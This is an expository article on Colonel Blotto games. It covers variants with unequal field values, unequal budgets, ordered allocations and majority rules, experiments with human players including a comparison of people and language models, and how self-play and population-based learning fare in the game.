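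A majority rule isn't necessary for an even split. Anbarci, Cingiz and Ismail (2020), in *Proportional resource allocation in dynamic n-player Blotto games*, let players add up the prizes they win and allow any number of players, with unequal budgets. Under the lottery rule, it is an equilibrium for each player to spend this amount on the current field:

remaining budget × (prize on this field) / (total of the prizes still to come, including this one)

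With equal prizes, this is an even split. Liu and colleagues, citing Li and Zheng, write that an even split is still a good strategy when players don't know how the other side has allocated its resources.

Equilibria under the lottery rule can be predictable even without sequential play. Friedman showed in 1958 that simultaneous two-player Blotto with this rule has a pure equilibrium in which both players spend in proportion to the prizes. Liu and colleagues studied the lottery rule with one player allocating first. Going first can't hurt that player, who can always commit to the allocation from the simultaneous equilibrium, and in some cases both players end up better off. By contrast, when the player with more units wins each field, a player who goes first in the running example wins one fewer field.

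Whether predictable play works depends on how much chance there is in each battle. Anbarci and colleagues extend their result to rules in which a player wins with probability xᵅ/(xᵅ + yᵅ), for any positive power α. The result can't hold for large α, where a small advantage nearly guarantees a win. With three equal fields, equal budgets and α = 4, a player who splits evenly against an even split expects to win 1.5 fields. A player who instead skips the first field and spends half the budget on each of the others wins each of those with probability 0.84, and expects to win 1.67 fields. As α grows, the rule approaches the one in ordinary Blotto, and an even split becomes as easy to exploit as (2,2,2,2,2).

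## Blotto with unequal fields, unequal budgets or a majority rule

Chess and Go differ from Blotto in several ways at once, so they can't isolate the effect of interchangeable fields. A cleaner test keeps the secret, simultaneous choice and changes one other rule. If permutation symmetry were what makes Blotto non-transitive, cycles and the need to randomise should disappear along with it. In fact both can survive without the symmetry, and the need to randomise can disappear while the symmetry remains:

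| Game | Interchangeable fields? | Cycles? | Must optimal play be random? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three fields worth 4, 3 and 2 points, 9 units each | no | yes | yes |
| Three fields worth 4, 2 and 1 points, 9 units each | no | no | no |
| Three fields, allocations in non-decreasing order, 10 units each | no | yes | yes |
| Five fields, 15 units against 10 | yes | not defined | yes |
| Five fields, 15 units against 2 | yes | not defined | no |
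| Five fields, 10 units each, most fields wins | yes | yes | yes |

### Fields of different value

Suppose three fields are worth 4, 3 and 2 points, each player has nine units, and the payoff is the value of the fields won minus the value of the fields lost. The fields are no longer interchangeable, but any two are together worth more than the third, so a player who wins two and loses one still comes out ahead. Every win in the game with equal fields therefore remains a win, and some draws become wins. Every cycle also remains, including those among rearrangements of a single allocation. For example, (1,5,3) beats (5,3,1) by one point, (3,1,5) beats (1,5,3) by three, and (5,3,1) beats (3,1,5) by five.

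Every allocation loses to some other allocation, because the two-unit move still works. Even (4,3,2), which divides the units in proportion to the values, loses to (2,4,3) by one point.

With values of 4, 2 and 1, the first field is worth more than the other two together, so whoever puts more units there wins. If both players put the same number there, whoever puts more on the second field wins. The allocations are therefore strictly ranked, with (9,0,0) at the top. Cycles arise when a player can give up one field to win others that are worth more in total. This is always possible with three or more equal fields and enough units, but also with many sets of unequal fields.

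An optimal strategy for the values 4, 3 and 2 uses six allocations:

| Allocation | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| (7,1,1) | 3/12 |
| (1,5,3) | 3/12 |
| (5,3,1) | 2/12 |
| (3,3,3) | 2/12 |
| (5,1,3) | 1/12 |
| (3,5,1) | 1/12 |

The first field gets 1, 3, 5 or 7 units equally often, the second 1, 3 or 5, and the third 1 or 3. These are Hart's odd distributions, and their averages, 4, 3 and 2, equal the fields' values. An opponent who puts y units on a field worth v gains y − v on average if y is at most 2v, and less than y − v if y is larger. Over the three fields, an opponent with nine units therefore gains at most 9 − 9 = 0 on average.

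This strategy uses four of the six rearrangements of (5,3,1), with unequal probabilities. No optimal strategy uses the other two, (1,3,5) and (3,1,5), because they put five units on a field worth only two points. Without the symmetry, even the maximum-entropy optimal strategy need not treat rearrangements alike, but optimal play still has to be random.

The first Nash cluster also stays nearly as large when the fields are unequal. Of the 55 allocations, 33 put no more than twice a field's value on any field, and each of these occurs in some optimal strategy. A player can give a small probability to any of the 27 that the table leaves out and adjust the probabilities of the other six so that each extra unit is still worth the same to the opponent on every field. The maximum-entropy equilibrium, which defines the cluster, therefore uses 33 allocations, compared with 37 when the three fields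 are equal.

For divisible budgets, *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2015) reviews the case in which both players have a budget of 1 and agree on the values v_j, which sum to 1. If no field is worth more than half the total, each player's amount on field j must be uniform between 0 and 2v_j. The average amount is v_j, in proportion to the field's value, and an opponent who puts y on the field again gains y − v_j. If one field is worth more than half, putting everything on it is optimal.

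To make the amounts add up, the player sorts the fields into three groups and draws a triangle whose sides are as long as the groups' total values. The player then uses the hemisphere method for three equal fields to pick a random point inside the triangle's inscribed circle. If r is the circle's radius and h is the point's distance from a side, each field in that side's group gets v_j × h/r. Multiplying each side's length by its distance from the point and adding the results gives twice the triangle's area, which is r times its perimeter. The perimeter is 1, so the amounts add up to 1.

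Head starts also break the symmetry. In *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism*, Vu and Loiseau (2021) let players hold units on some fields before the game begins, and let one player's units count for more than the other's. A player with enough budget to outbid the opponent's entire budget on every field at once can win with a fixed allocation. Apart from such trivial cases, Vu and Loiseau prove that suitable marginal distributions exist and use them to build a mixed strategy that is close to equilibrium when there are many fields.

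### Players who disagree about the values

When the players value the fields differently, one player's gain need not be the other's loss, and predictable play can be stable. Suppose Ann values three fields at 5, 1 and 3 points, Bob values them at 1, 5 and 3, and each has ten units. Then Ann playing (1,0,9) and Bob playing (0,1,9) is an equilibrium. Each wins their favourite field with a single unit, and they tie on the third. Ann scores 5 − 1 = 4 by her own values. If she gives up the third field to win the second, she scores 5 + 1 − 3 = 3. If she puts all ten units on the third field, she wins it but only ties on the first, and scores 3 − 1 = 2. By symmetry, Bob can't gain by switching either.

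In *Pure strategy Nash equilibria in non-zero sum colonel Blotto games* (2012), Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer worked out which valuations allow a pure-strategy equilibrium and gave an algorithm that finds one when it exists. Their 2015 paper, *An Experiment on Non-Zero Sum Colonel Blotto Games*, adds that some of these games have only one pure equilibrium, and that players in equilibrium don't always put more units on the fields they value more, as with Ann's single unit on her favourite field.

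This variant changes both the symmetry of the fields and the conflict between the players. The pure equilibrium comes from the second change, because Ann and Bob would rather divide the first two fields than fight over them. If both valued the fields at, say, 4, 3 and 2, each would have to randomise.

Disagreement about the fields' values can also create several equilibria with different payoffs, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. Kovenock and Roberson give an example in which 10% of the fields are worth the same to both players. Ann values half of the others nine times as much as Bob does, and Bob values the other half nine times as much as Ann does. The players have equal budgets, which they have to meet only on average, as in General Lotto. There are five pairs of equilibrium payoffs. In one, each player wins 82% of the total value by their own valuation. In the others, Ann and Bob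 win 93% and 54%, 87% and 76%, or either of these pairs reversed.

If budgets only have to balance on average, each player bids on a field as if in an auction where both sides pay their bids. The prize is the field's value divided by the value to that player of one more unit of budget. The value of an extra unit depends on how much the opponent bids, and more than one pair of these values can balance both budgets, so there can be several equilibria. These carry over to Blotto, where the budget must balance every time, if there are enough fields of each kind.

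### Allocations in a fixed order

*The Asymmetric Colonel Blotto Game* requires each allocation to be in non-decreasing order, which leaves only one allocation of each type. For example, a player may choose (0,1,2,3,4) but none of its 119 other rearrangements.

With two fields and equal budgets, every match is still a draw, so any strategy is optimal. With three fields and a divisible budget of 1, the amounts in any equilibrium must be uniform between these limits:

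| Field | Least | Most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0 | 1/3 |
| Second | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Third | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Each interval has length 1/3, so an extra unit is worth the same on all three fields. The order rule prevents an opponent from exceeding the limits on the first two fields, and exceeding the limit on the third wastes resources. As in ordinary Blotto with divisible budgets, optimal play must use infinitely many allocations, even though a player cannot rearrange them.

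One equilibrium picks a random point on the sides of the triangle with corners (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). These corners form a cycle in which each beats the one before it by two fields to one, and the first beats the last. With a budget of six units, the corners are (2,2,2), (0,3,3) and (1,1,4), the cycle that the two-unit move produced earlier.

With whole units, small games of this kind have an allocation that never loses, such as (1,2,3) when N = 6, because the order rule forbids the replies that would beat it. With ten or more units, every allocation on three fields loses to another. If the first field holds two or more units, the opponent can move two of them to the other fields, one to each, without breaking the order. If the first field holds zero or one, one of the other two fields must exceed the field before it by enough that the opponent can move two of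 its units in the same way. With N = 10, for example, (2,4,4) loses to (0,5,5), which loses to (1,3,6), which loses to (2,4,4).

The order rule helps a player with a larger budget, because the weaker player can no longer choose freely where to concentrate. With two fields, a player with a budget of 1 can win both for certain if the opponent has less than 2/3, compared with less than 1/2 in ordinary Blotto. If the opponent has 0.7, the stronger player can play optimally by choosing (0.1, 0.9) or (0.4, 0.6) with equal probability, and the weaker player by choosing (0, 0.7) or (0.3, 0.4) with equal probability. The stronger player then wins 3/4 of the fields on average. This share stays constant until the weaker player's budget reaches 4/5, where it drops to 2/3.

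The paper solves the three-field game for only some unequal budgets, and it gives no equilibrium for four or more fields with equal budgets. It reports that with four fields the marginals can't be uniform, which makes an equilibrium hard to guess.

### Unequal budgets

When one player has more units, the fields remain interchangeable, but the players choose from different lists of allocations, so the chains that define cycles no longer make sense. One can still ask whether the players must randomise.

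Let S be the stronger player's budget and W the weaker player's. Roberson's solution for divisible budgets and three or more equal fields has three cases:

- If W is at least 2S/K, the stronger player's amount on each field is uniform between 0 and 2S/K. The weaker player leaves each field empty with probability 1 − W/S, and otherwise draws from the same range. The stronger player wins by K(1 − W/S) fields on average.
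- If W is between S/(K−1) and 2S/K, the weaker player's whole budget is less than the largest amount in that range, so these marginals are no longer possible. The weaker player does worse than the formula in the first case predicts.
- If W is below S/(K−1), the weaker player's position is worse still. Below S/K, the stronger player can outbid W on every field at once and needs no randomness.

Kovenock and Roberson show that the first case carries over to fields of different values, if both players value each field the same and there are at least 2S/W fields of each value. Each field's range is then proportional to its value. *An Algorithmic Solution to the Blotto Game using Multi-marginal Couplings* (Perchet, Rigollet and Le Gouic, 2022) computes solutions for more general combinations of values and budgets, but its method still needs enough symmetry among the fields.

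For whole units, Dziubiński solved many cases in 2025. With 15 units against 10 on five fields, the stronger player wins by 5/3 fields on average, the same as with divisible budgets. The stronger player puts 1, 3 or 5 units on each field with equal probability. The weaker player can randomly shuffle one of these allocations:

| Allocation | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| (6,4,0,0,0) | 1/2 |
| (6,2,2,0,0) | 1/3 |
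| (4,4,2,0,0) | 1/6 |

The weaker player always leaves two or three of the five fields empty. Each field gets no units with probability 1/2, and 2, 4 or 6 units with probability 1/6 each. If the stronger player puts y units on a field, with y between 1 and 7, the expected gain on that field is (y − 1)/6. With 15 units, the stronger player therefore gains at most (15 − 5)/6 = 5/3 on average.

Both players must randomise. If the stronger player knew the weaker player's allocation, it could put one more unit on every field and win all five. If the weaker player knew the stronger player's allocation, it could outbid the stronger player on the two fields with the fewest units. Those fields hold at most six units in total, so this takes at most eight units, and the weaker player then loses by at most one field.

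Requiring whole units sometimes changes the result. With 12 units against 10 on five fields, the stronger player wins by 2/3 of a field on average, compared with 5/6 if units were divisible. The stronger player can't divide 12 evenly among five fields, and a weaker player with an even budget can exploit this by using only even numbers. With an odd budget, the weaker player can't do this and loses some of the advantage.

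The largest unsolved range is where the weaker player has slightly more units than the stronger player's average per field, such as 8 to 11 units against 35 on five fields. Dziubiński also leaves open six cases with three fields, including 7 units against 5. When K divides S, the formula requires that S and K are both odd or both even, so it doesn't cover a player with 10 units on five fields facing a weaker opponent. Programs can compute such cases, but no formula covers them.

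Dziubiński also proposes a solution for the case where W equals S/K rounded down, in which the stronger player spreads evenly, but this isn't always optimal. With 15 units against 3 on five fields, (3,3,3,3,3) guarantees a margin of only four fields, because the weaker player can tie one. Shuffling (4,4,4,2,1) wins by an average of at least 4.2 fields against every reply.

If the weaker player has only two units, (3,3,3,3,3) always wins all five fields. The stronger player therefore has no reason to randomise, even though the fields are still interchangeable.

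### Winning more fields than the opponent

In elections or wars, the margin of victory may not matter. Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński study two rules that ignore it. Under the first, a player scores +1 for winning more fields than the opponent. Under the second, a player must win more than half of all fields, so tied fields can lead to a draw even when one player wins more fields than the other. Both rules keep the permutation symmetry. The first also leaves unchanged which allocations beat which, so every cycle remains.

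Optimal play changes because the payoff is no longer a sum over fields. It now depends on how often a player wins enough fields in the same game, which is determined by the joint distribution, not just the marginals. For example, playing A = (0,2,4,0,4), B = (2,4,0,2,2) and C = (4,0,2,4,0) equally often is optimal in ordinary Blotto. The allocation (3,3,1,3,0) breaks even against this mixture in ordinary Blotto, but under either new rule it beats A and B and loses to C, for an average payoff of +1/3.

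A different mixture with the same marginals does better. It plays, equally often, the nine allocations that combine the first three numbers of A, B or C with the last two of any of them. Against this mixture, (3,3,1,3,0) gets four wins, two draws and three losses, an average of +1/9, so the mixture is still not optimal. Shuffling (4,3,2,1,0) is optimal if the player who wins more fields wins the game. As in ordinary Blotto, it breaks even against the types with at most four units per field and beats the rest on average.

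With three fields and equal divisible budgets, playing for a majority is equivalent to playing for the number of fields won. Neither player can win all three fields, so unless a field ties, every game ends two to one. Any strategy whose amount on each field is uniform between 0 and 2/3 of the budget is therefore optimal under a majority rule too. Weinstein's *Two notes on the blotto game* gives a simple one, whose allocations lie along lines instead of filling an area.

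For more fields, much less is clear. Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński prove that even finding the best reply to a given mixed strategy is NP-hard under both rules, while in ordinary Blotto a player can find it quickly, one field at a time. Their proof starts from a hard problem, choosing k sets from a list so that together they cover as many elements as possible:

1. Each set becomes a field. The opponent picks an element at random and leaves empty exactly those fields whose sets contain it, putting too many units on the others for the player to win them.
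2. The game also has as many extra fields, which the opponent always leaves empty. The player wins these with one unit each, which is exactly half of all fields.
3. One more field decides the game. The player has k units left, and should put them on the k fields whose sets cover the most elements.

The difficulty of computing a best reply doesn't prove that finding an equilibrium is hard, and how hard that problem is remains unknown. Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński use the symmetry to work with unordered lists of numbers. To compare two lists, they count the ways to place K non-attacking rooks on a K × K chessboard, with each square marked as a win, a tie or a loss. They then solve a game with only a few strategies per player, add each side's best reply from the full game, and repeat until no reply improves on the current solution. This method solved games with 25 units on 20 fields at least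 80 times faster than the full payoff table alone could be filled in.

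## How people and learning programs play Blotto

A Blotto player can play safely without mixing evenly over all permutations. With 120 units and six fields, for example, a player who pairs up the fields needs only 41 allocations, chosen by one random number. Czarnecki and colleagues thought Blotto requires mixing evenly over all permutations, and wrote that this "is difficult for a human player to achieve". Experiments can still show how close people come to optimal play, and whether shuffling is the part they find hard.

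### Tournaments with 120 units and six fields

*Multi-dimensional iterative reasoning in action* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) reports on online tournaments with 6,533 players: 4,605 students from game theory classes in 25 countries and 1,928 readers of the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist. Each player entered one allocation, which was matched against every other entry. A player's score was the average number of fields won per match, and neither player won a tied field.

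Players chose thousands of different allocations, but eight types made up more than 40% of the entries. The table shows six of them and the winner:

| Allocation, in any order | Share of students | Share of readers | Score among students | Score among readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (20,20,20,20,20,20) | 11.4% | 11.1% | 2.33 | 2.09 |
| (30,30,30,30,0,0) | 11.2% | 13.3% | 2.92 | 2.90 |
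| (120,0,0,0,0,0) | 4.7% | 2.4% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| (40,40,40,0,0,0) | 4.1% | 4.5% | 2.78 | 2.81 |
| (24,24,24,24,24,0) | 2.8% | 4.0% | 3.12 | 2.94 |
| (30,30,29,29,1,1) | 2.2% | 2.5% | 3.27 | 3.18 |
| Winner: (2,31,31,31,23,2), in this order | under 1% | under 1% | 3.83 | 3.77 |

Arad and Rubinstein argue that players can't compare hundreds of millions of allocations, so they decide on a few features: how many fields to reinforce with more than 20 units, which last digits to use, and which fields get the larger numbers. For the first two features, people reason in steps. Putting 24 units on each of five fields wins those five against the even split, and putting 30 on each of four fields wins those four against the 24s. For the last digit, 31 units win a field against the many players who put 30 there. Students who chose the even split took a median of 113 seconds, while those who reinforced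 four fields took 192.

The same allocation won among the students and among the readers. The winning reader explained that two units on each weakly defended field would beat everyone who put none or one there. The reader chose the edge fields for this, expecting other players to neglect them too. Each of the 30 best allocations in the two tournaments put one, two or three units on exactly two fields. The winner of a 1990 contest with 100 units and ten fields also defended some fields weakly, alternating 17 units and 3.

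These winners did well because they guessed what the crowd would do. An opponent who knew the 2012 winner could win five of the six fields by playing (8,37,37,0,30,8). Choosing at random among the 41 paired allocations wins an average of at least 120/41 (about 2.93) fields against any opponent. That is more than the even split scored, but far less than the winners scored.

The players didn't treat the fields alike. Among the students, 22% left the sixth field empty and 19% the first, but only 11% left the third or the fourth empty. Students were also more likely to put exactly 30 units on the third field (19%) than on the sixth (12%). In Arad and Rubinstein's regression, players who put fewer units on both edge fields than on any middle field scored 0.19 of a field higher among the students and 0.14 higher among the readers. Players who reinforced four fields scored about 0.5 higher, so choosing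 good numbers mattered more than choosing where to put them.

A tournament with one entry per person can show whether the entries as a group resemble an optimal mixture, but not whether an individual can randomise. These entries didn't resemble one. Their scores differed, whereas in equilibrium all the allocations in use would have scored the same.

### Repeated play in the laboratory

In Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta's *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (2011), 128 students played in pairs, dividing tokens over eight boxes. The stronger player in each pair had 200 tokens and the weaker had 120. Each student played 15 rounds under the usual rule and 15 under the lottery rule, where more tokens only improve the chance of winning a box. Half of the students met a randomly chosen opponent each round, and the other half kept the same opponent throughout.

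Under the usual rule, in Roberson's solution for divisible budgets, the stronger player draws the number of tokens for each box uniformly between 0 and 50. The weaker player leaves each box empty with probability 0.4 and otherwise draws from the same range. The students in the experiment played much as the theory predicts. The stronger player won 71% of the boxes, compared with a predicted 70%, and only 0.5% of the choices exceeded 50 tokens.

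Individually, they were more predictable. When opponents changed every round, the stronger player repeated the previous round's number in a box 52% of the time, and the weaker player did so 36% of the time. Players also tended to put more tokens in a box they had just won. With a fixed opponent, who could notice such habits, the repetition rate fell to 18% for the stronger player and 24% for the weaker player. Repetition had no measurable effect on earnings against changing opponents, but against a fixed opponent, players who varied their numbers earned more, as long as the changes weren't too large.

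People can thus become less predictable when being predictable hurts their results, but they still favoured some boxes. Under the usual rule, the stronger players put an average of 27 tokens in the third box and 22 in the last, perhaps partly because the cursor always started in the first box.

Under the lottery rule, the only equilibrium is an even split, with 25 tokens in every box for the stronger player and 15 for the weaker, so neither player needs to randomize. Players chose exactly these numbers less than half the time, and hardly more often in the last five rounds than in the first five. The difficulty of randomizing is therefore not the only reason people depart from equilibrium in Blotto.

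People often spread their units over more fields than they need to win, even when the fields have unequal values. *Majoritarian Blotto contests with asymmetric battlefields* reports this behavior, which the equilibrium predicts, in an experiment where one field was worth more than the others and the player who captured a majority of the total value won.

### People against language models

*Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) compared people with language models, the programs behind chatbots. Each entry was a division of 100 units over nine equal fields, and the entry that won more fields won the match. Every entry in a tournament met every other once, earning one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

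The first tournament had 205 entries, all from people. The second had 207 entries from people and one from each of several models. The third had 207 entries from people and 207 from 26 models, which ranged from small, older ones to leading models of 2025. People took the top ten places in all three. The allocation (4,13,3,17,21,3,21,5,13) won the first two tournaments and came fourth in the third. Players submitted all three entries on one form before seeing any results, so its success doesn't show that a known winner is hard to beat.

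In the third tournament, people won an average of 4.63 fields per match and the models 4.37. The average points published for each model imply that a human entry won about 238 of its 413 matches (counting a draw as half) and a model's entry about 175. But entries from the four best models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, GPT-5 and o3) averaged 268 to 294 points, more than the average person. Weaker models, many of them small, pulled down the models' overall average.

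Dagaev and colleagues sorted the entries by the number of fields with more than 11 units, since an even split gives each field about 11:

| Fields with more than 11 units | Share of people | Share of model entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.8% | 27.1% |
| 6 to 8 | 16.4% | 13.6% |
| 5 | 48.3% | 18.8% |
| 2 to 4 | 26.5% | 13.0% |

The model shares add up to only about 73%. An entry falls outside these groups only if it puts at most 11 units on every field, which uses at most 99 units. More than a quarter of the model entries therefore seem to have left at least one unit unused, most likely by putting 11 on every field. Such an entry loses to every allocation with more than 11 units on five or more fields, and almost two thirds of the people entered one of those. The models also varied the last digits of their numbers less than people did, with about 85% ending in 0, 1 or 2.

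The study describes an even split as level 0 reasoning and counts one more level for each field that a player gives up to strengthen the others. Each of these allocations beats the one before it:

- Level 1: (12,12,12,12,12,12,12,12,4)
- Level 2: (14,14,14,14,14,14,14,1,1)
- Level 3: (16,16,16,16,16,16,2,1,1)
- Level 4: (19,19,19,19,19,2,1,1,1)

A majority of nine fields is five, so the logic no longer holds after level 4. A player with only four strong fields must also gain something on the weak ones. The results fit this account. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, people who used level 4 earned 34 to 44 more points per tournament than those who used level 0. Levels 1 to 3 gave no reliable advantage, and levels above 4 gave a smaller advantage in the first tournament and none in the others.

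In the third tournament, the three people with eight strong fields won 5.6 fields per match, more than any other group, but had no significant advantage in points. They won by wide margins against opponents who split their troops almost evenly, but wide margins earned no extra points, and a player with five strong fields could beat them five to four.

Dagaev and colleagues acknowledge that the levels describe allocations and not what anyone was thinking. The models might have answered differently if given other prompts. People barely changed their entries between tournaments, even though they were told on the form that the opponents would differ.

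### Learning by beating the latest opponent

A learning program can improve at many games through self-play, in which it repeatedly trains to beat its own latest version. In Blotto, self-play can bring the program back to strategies it has already used. With 10 units on five fields, for example, a program that starts with (4,3,2,1,0) can move through the cyclic shifts of that allocation, each a best reply to the one before, and return to the start after five steps. Each new version beats the last by three fields, the largest possible margin, but the program ends up no stronger than when it started.

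Artiglio and colleagues explain the problem in General Lotto, where a player chooses a distribution with a fixed average. If a strategy plays some number x especially often, an opponent can play a number slightly above x just as often, and play 0 a little more often to keep the average the same. This reply has a peak of its own, so the same trick beats it. Best replies therefore lead away from the equilibrium, which has no such peaks.

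Even a program that trains against an optimal strategy scores no better by copying it than by always playing one of the allocations it uses. In the same game, each of the 381 allocations that can appear in an optimal strategy is a best reply to any optimal strategy. One of them is (4,4,1,1,0), which an opponent can beat by three fields.

### Training against a population

A program can train against several of its earlier versions instead of only its latest one. Czarnecki and colleagues tested how many it needs, using the payoff tables they had built for real and artificial games. They started with a population of the weakest strategies in a table. At each step, they replaced the oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. They chose the weakest to imitate learning methods that improve in small steps.

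In the real-world games, small populations kept cycling among strategies weaker than the strongest one. Above a critical size, which differed between games, the population converged to the strongest strategy in almost all experiments. In the Elo game, where results depend only on ratings, a population of one was enough. In the disc game, the continuous version of rock-paper-scissors, populations of every size kept cycling.

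The difference arises because the process can stop only when no strategy beats the population on average, meaning that playing all its members equally often is optimal. In the Elo game, the top-rated player alone is optimal. In the disc game, the members' positions would have to average exactly to the centre of the disc, which randomly placed points almost never do.

The discussion of the experiment doesn't cover Blotto, but the same condition applies to it. With 10 units on five fields, the population could settle on A = (0,2,4,0,4), B = (2,4,0,2,2) and C = (4,0,2,4,0), which are optimal when played equally often. A population of one or two can never settle, because optimal play uses at least three allocations.

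A population of four different allocations can't settle either. Optimal play puts 0, 2 and 4 units on a field equally often, and 1 and 3 units equally often. With four equally likely allocations, each number's probability must be a multiple of 1/4, so the only possibility is 1 and 3 units half the time each. Every field would then always hold an odd number of units, but five odd numbers can't add up to 10. Adding a member can therefore make settling impossible. Even with three members, the rule doesn't steer the population towards a set like A, B and C, so it might go on cycling.

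Czarnecki and colleagues also proved a theorem about a stricter rule, under which a new strategy must beat every member of the population. If the population contains a whole Nash cluster, the new strategy must belong to a stronger cluster. It can't come from the same cluster, because it would have to beat itself. It can't come from a weaker one, because a player mixing strategies from the population's cluster can average at least 0 against anything weaker.

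The theorem suggests keeping a varied population, but cluster sizes can greatly overstate how many strategies that population needs. The top cluster in this Blotto game has 381 allocations, yet A, B and C are enough to show that a program has reached the top. No allocation beats all three, because one that did would win on average against an optimal strategy. The size of the top cluster therefore doesn't measure how hard it is to train a program to play Blotto safely.

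### Learning from the whole history of play

In fictitious play, each player chooses the best reply to the mix of moves the opponent has made so far. In any finite two-player zero-sum game, the long-run frequencies of the players' moves approach optimal play, even if the moves themselves keep changing.

*An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* uses this method to choose among the game's equilibria, which are so numerous that equilibrium theory alone predicts little about which allocations people will choose. The simulation ran for 50 million rounds and treated all rearrangements of an allocation as one type, which reduced about 234.5 million allocations to a more manageable 436,140 types.

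This shortcut builds in the shuffling that a learner in ordinary Blotto would have to discover. If both players have five units for three fields, start with (2,2,1) and always shuffle their numbers, the best reply is (3,2,0), which wins by 1/3 of a field on average. It draws with itself and no other type beats it on average, so both players keep choosing it. Without shuffling, (0,3,2) beats (3,2,0), (2,0,3) beats (0,3,2), and (3,2,0) beats (2,0,3), so players can keep switching. The simulation therefore can't predict which fields people will favour.

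Tied fields count for neither player in this version, so the game isn't zero-sum and convergence isn't guaranteed here either. After 50 million rounds, the learned strategy used 11,008 types. The most likely was (20,20,20,20,20,20), which was also the most common single allocation in Arad and Rubinstein's data. Eight of the nine allocations that people chose most often belonged to the 30 most likely types in the simulation. The learned strategy never used the other one, (120,0,0,0,0,0).

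The match is weaker further down the list. Rearrangements of (30,30,30,30,0,0) were about as common among people as the even split, but ranked only 19th in the simulation. The numbers that won both tournaments, 31, 31, 31, 23, 2 and 2, ranked 272nd. They won by exploiting opponents who choose round numbers and leave fields empty, and learners that have played millions of rounds no longer face such opponents.
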